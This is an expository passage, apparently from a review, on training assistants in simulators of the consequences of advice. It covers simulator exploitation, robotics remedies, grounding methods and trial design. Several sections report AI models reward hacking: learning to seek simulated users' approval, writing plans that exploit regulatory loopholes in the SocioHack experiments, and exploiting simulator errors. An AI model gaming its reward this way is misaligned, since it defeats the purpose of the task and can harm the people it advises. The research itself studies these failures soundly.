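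Training can exploit more simulator errors with advice than with these tasks, because the outcome of advice can't be checked against a database. For career advice, a model has to simulate what happens to the person's career as well as the person. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users may agree with an assistant's errors, so training can teach the assistant to seek their approval instead of completing the task.

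### Loopholes in the rules

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) wanted training to find flaws in society's rules rather than in the simulator. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 were invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 were the same institutions moved into fictional worlds.

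The policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, read the rules and the scoring method, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. It was not asked to look for loopholes. The simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the plan to a hidden list of possible actions, worked out their effects from hidden written rules, and calculated a score. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

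Training led the model to produce plans that obeyed the wording of a regulation but defeated its purpose. In an environment about airline tickets, one plan combined enough gaps in the fare rules to match nine of the ten later amendments. The table shows the share of known loopholes found (recall) and the share of plans that matched a known loophole (precision). All four methods were allowed the same number of plans.

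| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, invented | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of plans, no training | 53.8% | 84.3% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with new rules | 42.8% | 79.3% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 78.7% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Training | 61.3% | 90.9% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Training mattered less than the 61% figure suggests, because the same model found 54% of the real loopholes without any training. It may have already read about them, since the researchers took them from public sources such as news reports. Training did no better than evolutionary search on the invented institutions, and worse than a single untrained batch on the fictional ones. Some of what the model learned did carry over, though. On the invented and fictional institutions, the best version trained on the real regulations beat versions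 trained directly on those institutions by more than 15 points, although picking the best version after testing inflates that lead.

If the simulator was right about these plans, they are reward hacking without model exploitation. They would have worked in reality, but the score didn't capture the regulation's purpose. An assistant trained on perfectly simulated careers could similarly learn to recommend abusing a benefit scheme if the evaluator counted only the client's income.

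### Was the policy gaming the simulator?

A plan could also score well because Gemini misread it or misjudged its effects. Of the several checks Liu and colleagues made for this, the matches with real amendments are the most reassuring, since a plan that scored well only because of such an error would be unlikely to match a loophole that regulators later closed. Human annotators agreed with the automatic matching on 93 of 100 pairs.

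But the untrained model's plans already matched known amendments 84% of the time, so a high match rate partly reflects what this model tends to write about such regulations, regardless of how well the plans score. After removing near-duplicates, 12.8% of the trained model's plans for real regulations matched no known amendment, as did about a third of its plans for the other institutions. Liu and colleagues count these as possible new loopholes, but some could be plans that exploited the simulator's errors. Gemini 3 Flash served as the simulator and also rated how feasible the plans were, so it could have repeated its own mistakes in the ratings.

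The researchers also asked two people to check how the simulator had translated 64 plans into actions. The annotators accepted 89.8% of the translations, counting each person's verdict separately. Both accepted all 18 translations in which the simulator had recorded no action, but at least one objected to 12 of the 46 in which it had recorded some. Both rejected only one of those 12, so many of them were probably debatable readings. The annotators didn't see the resulting scores, so the check can't show whether the doubtful readings tended to favour the policy. It also didn't cover the later steps, where the simulator worked out effects and scores.

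In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues checked whether the policy model could predict the simulator's scores. They assembled 441 pairs of plans written for identical prompts, with only one plan in each pair having earned a positive score. They showed the model each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time overall, but 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it was largely favouring the first plan. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the loopholes weren't simply a product of gaming the simulator.

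The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. Training makes high-scoring plans more likely whether or not the model knows why they score well, so a model can learn to write them without being able to pick them out when asked. The robot controllers exploited their simulators though they couldn't answer questions about them. The paper also identifies the tested model only as "the policy LLM", so the test may have used the original version, whose answers couldn't show what training had taught.

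The near-chance result is also about equally strong evidence against both explanations, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The policy should have predicted the simulator's scores well if it had learned real loopholes and the simulator had scored them correctly, and also if it had learned the simulator's quirks.

A stronger test would be to give plans from before and after training to a different simulator, much as Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, or to experts in each regulation. If the trained model's advantage disappeared, the policy had probably learned to exploit Gemini's errors. If it remained, the loopholes would more likely be in the rules, unless the second simulator shared the first one's errors.

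## Training methods that limit exploitation

Robotics researchers have trained controllers in imperfect simulators since at least the 1990s and have developed several ways to stop training from exploiting a simulator's errors. Some methods make the simulator more accurate or more varied, while others keep the controller away from situations where the simulator is probably wrong. Each method has a counterpart for advice simulators, but most of those counterparts are untested.

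### Fitting, noise and randomisation

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) simulated a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They wrote equations for how the robot interacts with its surroundings and set the parameters from measurements, an approach called system identification. They also added random errors, or noise, which stops a controller from relying on details that a real robot wouldn't reproduce. With suitable noise, controllers evolved in the simulation behaved almost identically on the real robot.

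Simulated noise has to resemble real errors. Simulations usually gave each sensor independent noise, but *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality* (Meeden, 1998) showed that some groups of sensors have correlated errors. Controllers transferred better to the real robot when the simulated noise included this correlation.

Domain randomisation varies properties of the simulator, such as friction or lighting, so the policy has to work in many versions of the world. Tobin and colleagues made the method well known in 2017 by training an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures and then using it on a real robot.

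For career advice, system identification would mean fitting the simulator to records of what people did after receiving advice and how it turned out. Developers would add noise to the outcomes that are most uncertain in the records, such as how long it takes to find a new job. Randomisation would vary quantities whose true value is fixed but unknown, such as the average effect of joining a start-up on earnings.

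Noise and randomisation don't remove a consistent bias. If resigning lowers earnings by 12% but the simulator predicts a 5% rise, adding noise that averages zero leaves the average prediction at +5%, and training still teaches the assistant to recommend resigning. Drawing the effect uniformly from between −20% and +10% would lower the average to −5%, but the developer would have to suspect the error to choose that range.

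Two experiments described earlier roughly test these methods with language models. Zeng and colleagues' more varied simulated customer resembles domain randomisation, and Suh and colleagues' simulator trained on real messages resembles system identification. Both produced better assistants than the alternatives, but neither simulated what happened to anyone after the conversation.

### Short rollouts from real states

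*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The policy acts in the real environment, and a model learns from the recorded results. The algorithm then starts many short simulated rollouts from recorded states, updates the policy on them, and repeats the cycle. Model errors have only a few steps to build up, and each new round of real data can correct those the policy has begun to exploit.

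The researchers tested rollout lengths on Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator that stood in for reality. The best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, even though the model was still reasonably accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The model's predicted returns for the trained policy closely tracked the policy's returns in the simulator, so there was little sign of exploitation.

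The theory was less encouraging, because Janner and colleagues' first guarantee for these rollouts was strongest at a length of zero, which means not using the model at all. They could justify short rollouts only after measuring how fast the model's error grew as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

Short rollouts for advice could start from recorded points in people's careers, but they would need an estimate of the value of each person's position at the end of the rollout, to account for later benefits and harms. Fresh data would be harder to get. MBPO learned the Hopper task from the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience, whereas a developer would have to let the assistant advise real people and then wait months before correcting the simulator.

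Newer methods adjust rollout length automatically. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a related idea to training the model itself. Its model of a four-legged robot stayed coherent for 160 steps, while one trained with a fixed length of eight steps collapsed. But the policies trained in the two models showed no clear difference, so a simulator that stays coherent for longer isn't necessarily better for training policies.

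No one seems to have published a test of MBPO-style training for advice. The closest evidence involving language comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, who found that agents' actions transferred much better from a simulated online shop when the simulation started from real search results.

### Penalising disagreement

Sometimes a developer has a fixed set of records and can't collect more. A common precaution is to train several models separately on those records, which together form an ensemble. The models tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ where they have little. The pessimistic reward subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

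$$\tilde r=\bar r-\lambda u.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average predicted value, $u$ is the disagreement, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose four simulators predict how much better off the person with the start-up offer will be, and two of them wrongly assume that the person can keep their share options for years after resigning. The simulators' disagreement is the standard deviation of the four predictions.

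| Reply | Predictions | Average | Disagreement | Reward, $\lambda=0.5$ | Reward, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Resign now" | 10, 10, 2, 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "Cash in the options, then resign" | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |

Without a penalty, "Resign now" scores higher than the safer reply, 6 to 4. The safer reply scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3, so $\lambda = 0.5$ is too small to change the result. If all four simulators made the mistake and predicted 10, the disagreement would be zero and "Resign now" would score 10 for any $\lambda$.

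Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved that a policy's penalised value can't exceed its real value if such a penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which the simulator's error could distort the prediction. In the table, if the true value of "Resign now" is 2, the average is 4 points too high, and a penalty of 4 exactly corrects it. When all four simulators are wrong, the error is 8 and the penalty is zero, so the guarantee fails.

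Nobody can calculate the true error in advance, so Yu and colleagues used a substitute that comes with no guarantee. Each model in their ensemble predicts a range of outcomes, and the penalty is based on the widest range. A range can be wide even when the models agree, as when four simulators all give a start-up the same 50% chance of failure. Penalising the range therefore discourages risky choices even when their risks are well understood, while penalising disagreement discourages choices on which the simulators have little data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the usual ensemble variance mixes the two.

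The penalty's effect varied widely between tests. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle, but the records only showed it running straight ahead. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 14, while MOPO, which has one, scored 2,531, above the best recorded run. But with records of expert and weaker hopping, MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56, and copying the recorded actions 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to match an expert whose decisions are in its data.

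It is hard to choose $\lambda$ well. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that ensemble penalties tracked the model's true error better than the alternatives, but that the best penalty sizes and rollout lengths differed greatly from those in the MOPO paper. In the 2026 experiments with the four-legged robot, a larger penalty narrowed the gap between predicted and actual reward but lowered the predicted reward. A robotics researcher can try several values and see which controller walks best, but a developer of career advice would need data on what happened to people who received the advice.

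### Stopping where the data runs out

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. When the two most different predictions in the ensemble are further apart than a set threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which carries a large negative reward. The policy therefore can't gain reward from an attractive prediction in a situation the models have learned little about.

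Without this safeguard, the real performance of policies could fall quickly after a few hundred updates in three of the four robot tasks, even as their simulated scores kept improving. With it, learning was steady, and the score in the pessimistic simulator never rose much above the real one. But a pessimistic simulator can't make up for information missing from the records. On Hopper, the method scored 3,642 with records from a partly trained controller and 2,354 with records of random movements.

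An advice simulator could stop a rollout when it had too few records of similar people making similar choices, but the score for stopping would have to be chosen carefully. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops rollouts in unknown regions and gives a reward of zero from then on. Under that rule, if ordinary advice to resign scored −12, an assistant could score higher by giving advice so strange that the simulation stopped. A very low score would instead teach the assistant to give conventional advice to people with unusual jobs or illnesses, because the records contain few people like them.

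### Training the simulator against its exploiters

The penalties leave the simulator's errors in place and steer the policy away from them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead look for the errors that a policy could exploit and train the simulator to remove them. Their objective is

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\left|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\right|.$$

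$V_\pi(M)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in reality, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ is its value in the simulator. The formula selects the simulator whose largest error about any policy's value is smallest.

Searching every policy for that largest error would be impractical. Dann and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, it is at most a constant times the total one-step error that a policy can accumulate. An ordinary training algorithm can therefore look for exploitable errors if its reward is the simulator's error. Each round has three parts:

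1. A network called a critic learns to tell real next states from simulated ones.
2. The simulator learns to produce next states that the critic can't tell from real ones.
3. A separate policy learns to reach situations where the critic finds large errors, and its actions in the real environment provide the data for the next round.

Tests of the approach used control tasks, again with a physics simulator standing in for reality. In five tasks, the error in the regions that mattered most was lower than with ordinary training by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On a pendulum task, the error in the important regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so a developer who compared only average error would have chosen the ordinarily trained simulator, even though it was less accurate in the important regions.

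In four further experiments, policies trained entirely in the new simulators came close to the best possible real performance, while policies from ordinary simulators failed in three of them. These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from the new objective and how much from better data. In the accuracy tests, the ordinary simulator learned only from records that underrepresented the difficult regions, while the new one could collect more data there. In the policy tests, the two methods also collected different data.

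The data requirement is the main obstacle to using this method for advice. Each simulator in the policy tests learned from a million real steps. If one step were a month of one person's career, that would be more than 83,000 years of experience. The method also has to choose which actions to try, so real people would have to follow advice selected because the simulator was probably wrong about it, and some of that advice would be harmful. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes this kind of active sampling. They suggest reweighting existing records where it isn't possible, but they didn't test that alternative.

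They also propose using the same cycle for reward models in RLHF. The assistant trains against the current reward model, people correct the replies that exploited it, and the reward model is then trained on those corrections. This is much more practical, because a person can judge a reply in minutes. But these corrections are foresight feedback, so if the people share a false belief about consequences, the corrections can't fix it.

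### Where the robotics analogy breaks down

Jakobi and colleagues could write down equations for their robot and measure the parameters. No such equations exist for whether someone will resign or how they will feel a year later, and the effects are hard to measure. Levitt's estimate of the effect of quitting, for example, was imprecise. Models can be learned from data without known equations, as in MBPO, MOPO and MOReL, but those methods used large amounts of data about systems whose rules stayed the same.

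People also change their behaviour in response to advice, a problem that doesn't arise when a robot learns to walk across a floor. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares this problem with the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that a policy based on past behaviour can fail once people adapt to it. If an assistant told thousands of applicants to demand six months' guaranteed pay, start-ups might change their offers or stop hiring people who asked. Records from before the assistant's release would not contain that response.

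Ensembles may lose the most effectiveness when the simulator is a language model. The robotics models start from different random settings, so they tend to make different guesses where data is scarce. Hossain and colleagues found that leading language models often share errors. Repeated runs of one model may differ even less. Meeden's correlated sensors were an early version of this problem, but she could compare their readings with a real robot.

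Simple ensembles of large language models also require too much compute to be practical, according to *POETS* (2026), which instead uses one shared network with several branches. This method was used to improve exploration, and it improved training on mathematics and coding problems. In a pessimistic simulator, the branches could make more similar mistakes because they share most of the network.

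### Pessimism in language models

There appear to be no published tests of ensemble penalties, a HALT rule or policy-aware training on a language model that simulates the consequences of advice. Researchers have tried related methods on reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) cites a 2023 method that penalises uncertainty using an ensemble of reward models, and a 2025 method that trains a pessimistic reward model. Reward models score a reply without predicting its consequences, so these results don't show whether disagreement within an ensemble of simulators reveals errors in a predicted career.

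*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained reasoning models on fixed data with different degrees of caution, then continued training them on newly generated answers. More cautious early training led to more reward hacking in the second stage, when the models produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. This contradicts the usual assumption that a policy kept closer to its starting model will be safer in that stage. The reward came from three small models trained on resampled versions of the same data. The experiment concerned reasoning problems, but a developer who trained an assistant cautiously on old career records could face the same risk when later training it in a simulator.

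## Grounding simulators in search, code and domain models

Penalties and short rollouts only limit the damage from a simulator's false beliefs. Grounding replaces some of those beliefs with information from outside the language model, which can come from four sources:

| Source | What enters the simulator | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Published facts | Outdated or missing public facts | False sources, misapplied facts, missing private facts |
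| Execution | The result of actually running an action | Wrong predictions of that result | Effects outside the run |
| Records | Logs of past actions and their results | Unrealistic responses | Situations missing from the logs |
| Domain model | Equations with measured quantities | Faulty arithmetic, implausible amounts | Wrong assumptions, especially about behaviour |

### Searching before forecasting

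As the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, Cassi's forecasting system first splits a question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For the start-up, the sub-questions might be whether the firm has raised money recently and how long similar firms last after doing so. The system then retrieves current information and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models make forecasts from the filtered information, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

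Search quality matters a lot. Alur and colleagues found that a fixed set of three queries to the weaker of two search providers barely improved forecasts on ForecastBench, lowering the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.122. Letting the model choose follow-up searches with the better provider lowered it to 0.114. On market questions where the model couldn't see the market price, search lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.085.

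Tests on past events can exaggerate the benefit of search, because a model may find the outcome online. According to *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), Google's date filter let through information from after the cutoff date on 71% of questions. To prevent this, Wang, Wang and Deng used a separate model to withhold web pages that might postdate the forecast in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). They asked eight recent models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Search improved all eight models' scores, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index (higher is better).

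Across the eight models, those that read more pages tended to gain more from search (rank correlation 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

Deciding what to look for before searching may also help. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 made slightly better forecasts when it built a quantitative model of the question first and then searched for its inputs. Its Brier score was 0.080, compared with 0.088 when it searched first, and it used about half as many searches. The test covered only 37 events, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a system that kept a running probability and a summary of the evidence between searches. This raised the system's Brier Index on market questions by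 5.3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4.

Search still leaves large errors. The best model in Wang and colleagues' test had a squared error only about 31% lower than always answering 50% would give. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant 50% answer, with or without search. The researchers traced failures to three mistakes: trusting unofficial reports over newer official statements, following a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, and applying correct evidence to the wrong case. A simulator could make the third mistake by finding accurate accounts for the start-up's parent company and treating them as the start-up's own.

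Some sources are also written to influence their readers. A start-up that is hiring, for example, has a reason to publish flattering stories about itself. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added invented news articles to the collection that small open models searched. With one model, a single article arguing for "yes" moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above it, compared with about 12% when the forecast was just repeated. Whether the articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site made almost no difference. Even without invented articles, search made these models' Brier scores worse, partly because their forecasts rose with the number of articles they found. Larger models may be more sceptical.

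### Running the action

Software is well suited to grounding because a developer can often run an action, see the result, and then restore the original state.

Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to predict the side effects of code changes in *Software World Models*, published in October. A coding agent can change one program, pass all of that program's tests, and still break other programs that depend on it. The researchers repeatedly restored a system to the same state, made a different change each time, and ran the affected parts, so any difference in breakage came from the change itself. They then trained a small coding model on the results.

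On new artificial systems, the trained model identified 59% of the components a change would affect, up from 44%, and left an average of 0.36 components broken per task, down from 0.60. On real software libraries it had not trained on, it identified 50%, up from 28%, and left 0.31 broken, down from 0.39. A conventional dependency map still predicted breakages better along the connections it recorded, but the learned predictions were better where the map had gaps, so the two complement each other.

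In some of their other tests, cheaply checking every component beat relying on predictions. Su and colleagues give a rule for when a check is worth its cost. Let $\beta$ be the predicted chance that a component breaks, $c_{\text{act}}$ the cost of protecting it in advance, $c_{\text{dmg}}$ the damage if it breaks, and $c_{\text{chk}}$ the cost of a check. Checking pays if

$$c_{\text{chk}}+\beta c_{\text{act}}<\min(c_{\text{act}},\ \beta c_{\text{dmg}}).$$

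The left side is the cost of checking and then protecting the component only if necessary. The right side is the cost of protecting it without checking or of doing nothing, whichever is lower. In the paper's main experiments, protection costs 0.05 and a breakage costs 0.25. A check is most valuable when the prediction makes protecting and doing nothing equally costly, which here happens when $\beta$ is 20%. It is then worth up to 0.04, compared with only 0.01 when $\beta$ is 5% or 80%.

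*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from October, uses a model's confidence to decide when to actually run a machine-learning experiment, which can take hours. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 497,000 earlier runs to predict what a program would print, including error messages and its final score. On new programs for 17 familiar tasks, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. On three unfamiliar tasks, the figures were 53.3% and 42.1%. Much of the advantage therefore depended on having records of the same task. The trained model was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

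An agent used these predictions to choose between programs, and ran its choice for real only when the simulator's confidence was low or the predicted score was a new best. Skipping the other runs saved 30–40% of the execution time. The five versions of this agent averaged between the 48th and 55th percentiles on the competition leaderboards, compared with the 45th for an agent without the simulator. Results varied enough between runs that some of these gains may be due to chance. The agent always based its final choice on a real score, so it couldn't select a program on its predicted score alone.

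Nobody can test a resignation by quitting and then restoring the old job. The closest test is a trial, such as spending a week's leave working at the start-up, which would show what the work is like but not whether the firm will survive.

### Learning from recorded environments

*Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026, is a simulator trained on more than 10 million records of agents using real software, including terminals, phones and search engines. Agents trained inside it improved on tests outside it, but how much they improved depended on the information the simulator had about the situation. The table shows scores on two tests of agents that use software tools.

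| Test | Before training | Simulator without detailed instructions | Simulator with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

The detailed instructions described hidden facts about each environment, such as the contents of a database, and specified how the simulator should respond at each turn. The paper attributes the poor results in the middle column to a lack of grounding. That is plausible, but the instructions also added errors and withheld information to make the tasks harder, so some of the gain may have come from practice on harder tasks.

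In another experiment, agents trained in 4,000 simulated office-style environments improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so training the simulator on real records helped.

Simulated search trained an agent better than a live search engine did. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent's score for finding information rose from 34.0 to 50.3 with the simulator and reached 45.6 with live search. Yet the simulator reproduced search less faithfully than any other area, scoring 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. The simulated search results came from invented worlds and were designed to give incomplete answers, so the agent learned to open pages and read them.

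This worked because the agent was learning a skill that doesn't depend on the simulated facts being true. But an assistant giving career advice would be learning what happens to people who resign, and invented outcomes would do harm.

### Calculating with a domain model

For some consequences of advice, a tested model can do the calculation. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, a study from MIT and Stanford, followed GPT-5.2's advice through simulated lives from age 22 to 89. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending and investing. Each simulated year then had four steps:

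1. The researchers drew a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced its figures with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote its advice.
3. A second language model turned the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. An economic model drew changes in pay, employment and investment returns, and calculated the person's wealth at the start of the next year.

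In one example, a 26-year-old had $62,223 a year after tax and $24,380 saved. The advice was to keep an emergency fund and invest perhaps 15–25% of gross pay. The second model converted this advice into spending of $44,378 and saving of $17,845. The economic model then drew a pay rise and modest investment gains and calculated that the person had $43,310 the following year, so no language model had to estimate that figure or track it from year to year.

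In the simulation, nearly everyone who followed the advice had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. The models recommended slightly lower saving in response to requests from people who hadn't used AI for financial guidance. This difference would be hard to see in a single reply, but by age 60 it added up to about 6% less wealth. Vereckey explains in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that the models also told people who had lost a job to cut spending too sharply, even when they had savings. The advice improved when requests included fuller financial details.

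These results assume that everyone follows the advice exactly, every year. In a study by Choi and colleagues, South Korean employees made only about half of the changes that an AI recommended. The results therefore estimate the effect of following the advice rather than the effect of giving it. The second language model could also misread vague advice, and the economic model would then make precise calculations from the wrong amounts.

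The economic model treats job changes as random events that on average bring a lasting rise in pay. Used unchanged for the start-up offer, it could wrongly predict a rise in pay, because the Danish workers who joined small start-ups earned less than comparable workers. A developer would have to replace the job-change part of the model with estimates for the kind of move the person is considering.

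Health has comparable domain models. The UVA/Padova simulator, for example, calculates how the blood sugar of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes responds to meals and insulin, and US regulators accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for some animal tests. A language model could advise on doses and the simulator could calculate the result. As with savings, someone would still have to estimate how closely patients follow the advice.

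### Dividing up the start-up decision

A simulator for the job-change case could combine these methods:

| Method | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Look up | The firm's published funding, the state of its industry, how often similar firms fail, legal notice rules |
| Ask the person | Both salaries, savings, monthly spending, the terms of their share options, how much more interesting work is worth to them |
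| Calculate | Money saved each month, how long savings would last, wealth under each outcome |
| Leave to the model's judgement | How this firm differs from similar ones, how long finding another job would take, whether the person will follow the advice |

Suppose the person takes home 4,000 a month now, would take home 3,600 at the start-up, and spends 3,000. The model judges that if the firm fails, it will do so after 14 months, and that finding another job will then take three months. Over those 17 months, staying adds 17,000 to the person's savings. Going adds 10,200 if the firm survives. If it fails, the person saves 8,400 and then spends 9,000 while looking for work, ending up 600 worse off than at the start (ignoring unemployment benefit). If $p$ is the chance that the firm fails, the expected cost of going is

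$$6{,}800(1-p)+17{,}600p=6{,}800+10{,}800p.$$

An error of ten percentage points in the model's estimate of $p$ changes the expected cost by 1,080. If more interesting work is worth 20,000 to the person over this period, going is the better choice on average whatever $p$ is. If it's worth 10,000, going is better only when $p$ is below about 30%. A forecast near 30% would then make the decision close, and asking the firm how many months of cash it has could be more useful than running another hundred rollouts.

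The person's savings cancel out of this comparison, but they determine whether the person can afford a failure. Someone who starts with no savings would have 8,400 when the firm fails, enough to cover 2.8 months of a three-month job search. With six months' spending saved at the start, they could cover 8.8 months.

Combining sources can also count the same loss twice. The Danish earnings loss is a ten-year average that already includes lower starting pay and outcomes for workers whose firms failed, so subtracting it from the start-up's salary as well would be a mistake.

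## Checking simulated consequences against observed ones

Even a careful calculation like this one depends on guesses, such as how long the job search would take and whether the person would follow the advice. Developers can find out how good a simulator's guesses are only by comparing them with what happens to real people. A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Save the simulator's predictions before any outcomes exist, along with the prompt, the settings and the rule for turning its text into numbers. Otherwise a developer could try many prompts and report the one that happened to fit.
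2. Decide at random which reply each person gets. One group might receive "go", another "wait", and a third an unrelated conversation. Only the reply can be random, because people choose for themselves whether to follow it.
3. Follow up everyone at the times named in the predictions, including people who ignored the advice.
4. Score probabilities, effects, rankings and missed harms separately. A simulator can do well on one and badly on another, as the 62-country climate study showed for realistic responses and accurate effects.

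| Prediction | Score | Simple forecast to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event, such as resigning | Brier score and calibration | The rate in earlier records |
| Effect of a reply | Squared error in the difference between groups | No effect |
| Which reply is better | Share of pairs in the right order | A coin toss |
| Severe harms | Share of actual harms it warned of, and number of false warnings | The same warning for everyone |

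*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives a template for the first step. The template also covers the exact outcome measure and the list of eligible models. The paper mainly proposes registering the plan before the model for the final test exists, because a prompt that pushes one model towards a desired answer often doesn't work on another.

Outcomes need exact definitions too. Vivalt drew up 14,103 forecasting questions from the plans of 39 economics papers, but only 5,307 matched a result the papers reported, and 1,459 passed all her checks. A question like "Will this person be better off?" would probably be even harder to check against a result unless the developer first decided who would measure what, and when.

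### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports the kind of trial this procedure needs, though its purpose was not to test a simulator. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and most then discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

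The researchers randomly varied three things about the assistant: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether its instructions asked for concrete actions, and whether it had personal information about the participant. This made eight groups. A ninth group, also randomly assigned, talked to the assistant about hobbies. Everyone answered questions about their well-being before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later.

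At the last of these, 75.6% of the advised participants said they had followed the advice. The assistant also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Giving the assistant personal information raised the share among advised participants from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither of the other two features had a reliable effect.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score and compared how much it had changed since the start. The table gives the differences with 95% intervals.

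| Comparison | Right after the conversation | 2–3 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Advised group minus hobby group | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advised group: followers minus non-followers | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Hobby group: followers minus non-followers | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Only the first row compares randomly assigned groups. It shows that personal advice initially left people slightly worse off than a chat about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared a few weeks later.

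The difference in improvement between people who followed suggestions and people who didn't was at least as large for suggestions about hobbies as for the advice. The followers had also improved more by the end of the conversation, before they had time to follow anything. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are. Someone who followed up only the advised participants would have seen the second row and might have credited the advice.

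A developer can't tell what would have happened without the advice unless they have a comparison group, no matter how many people they follow or for how long. This trial compared advice with another conversation, so it doesn't show how advised people fared compared with people who had no conversation.

### Who answers, and what they say

About 95% of participants came back for the second session, which paid a higher hourly rate, and 75.6% of those who returned reported following the advice. The share among all participants would be 72% if the missing 5% had all ignored the advice and 77% if they had all followed it. Levitt's coin-toss study had answers from only 36% of participants after six months. At that response rate, the overall share could be anywhere from 27% to 91%.

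Dropout distorts a comparison when it depends on people's outcomes. Suppose that advice has no effect on average, but the 10% of advised people who fare worst stop answering, and they average one point below the mean. The rest then average 0.11 points above the mean, a false benefit larger than any difference in well-being that Luettgau and colleagues reported between randomly assigned groups. People dropped out of those groups at similar rates, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out, since different kinds of people could have left each group.

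The trial measured whether people followed advice by asking them, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Suppose that, in both groups, 30% of the people who didn't follow the advice said they did. The true rates would then be 65% in the advised group and 42% in the hobby group. This over-reporting would raise both measured rates but shrink the difference between them from 23 percentage points to 16. A simulator that correctly predicted what people did would therefore look wrong on both rates and on the difference, so it should predict people's answers to the questionnaire separately from their behaviour.

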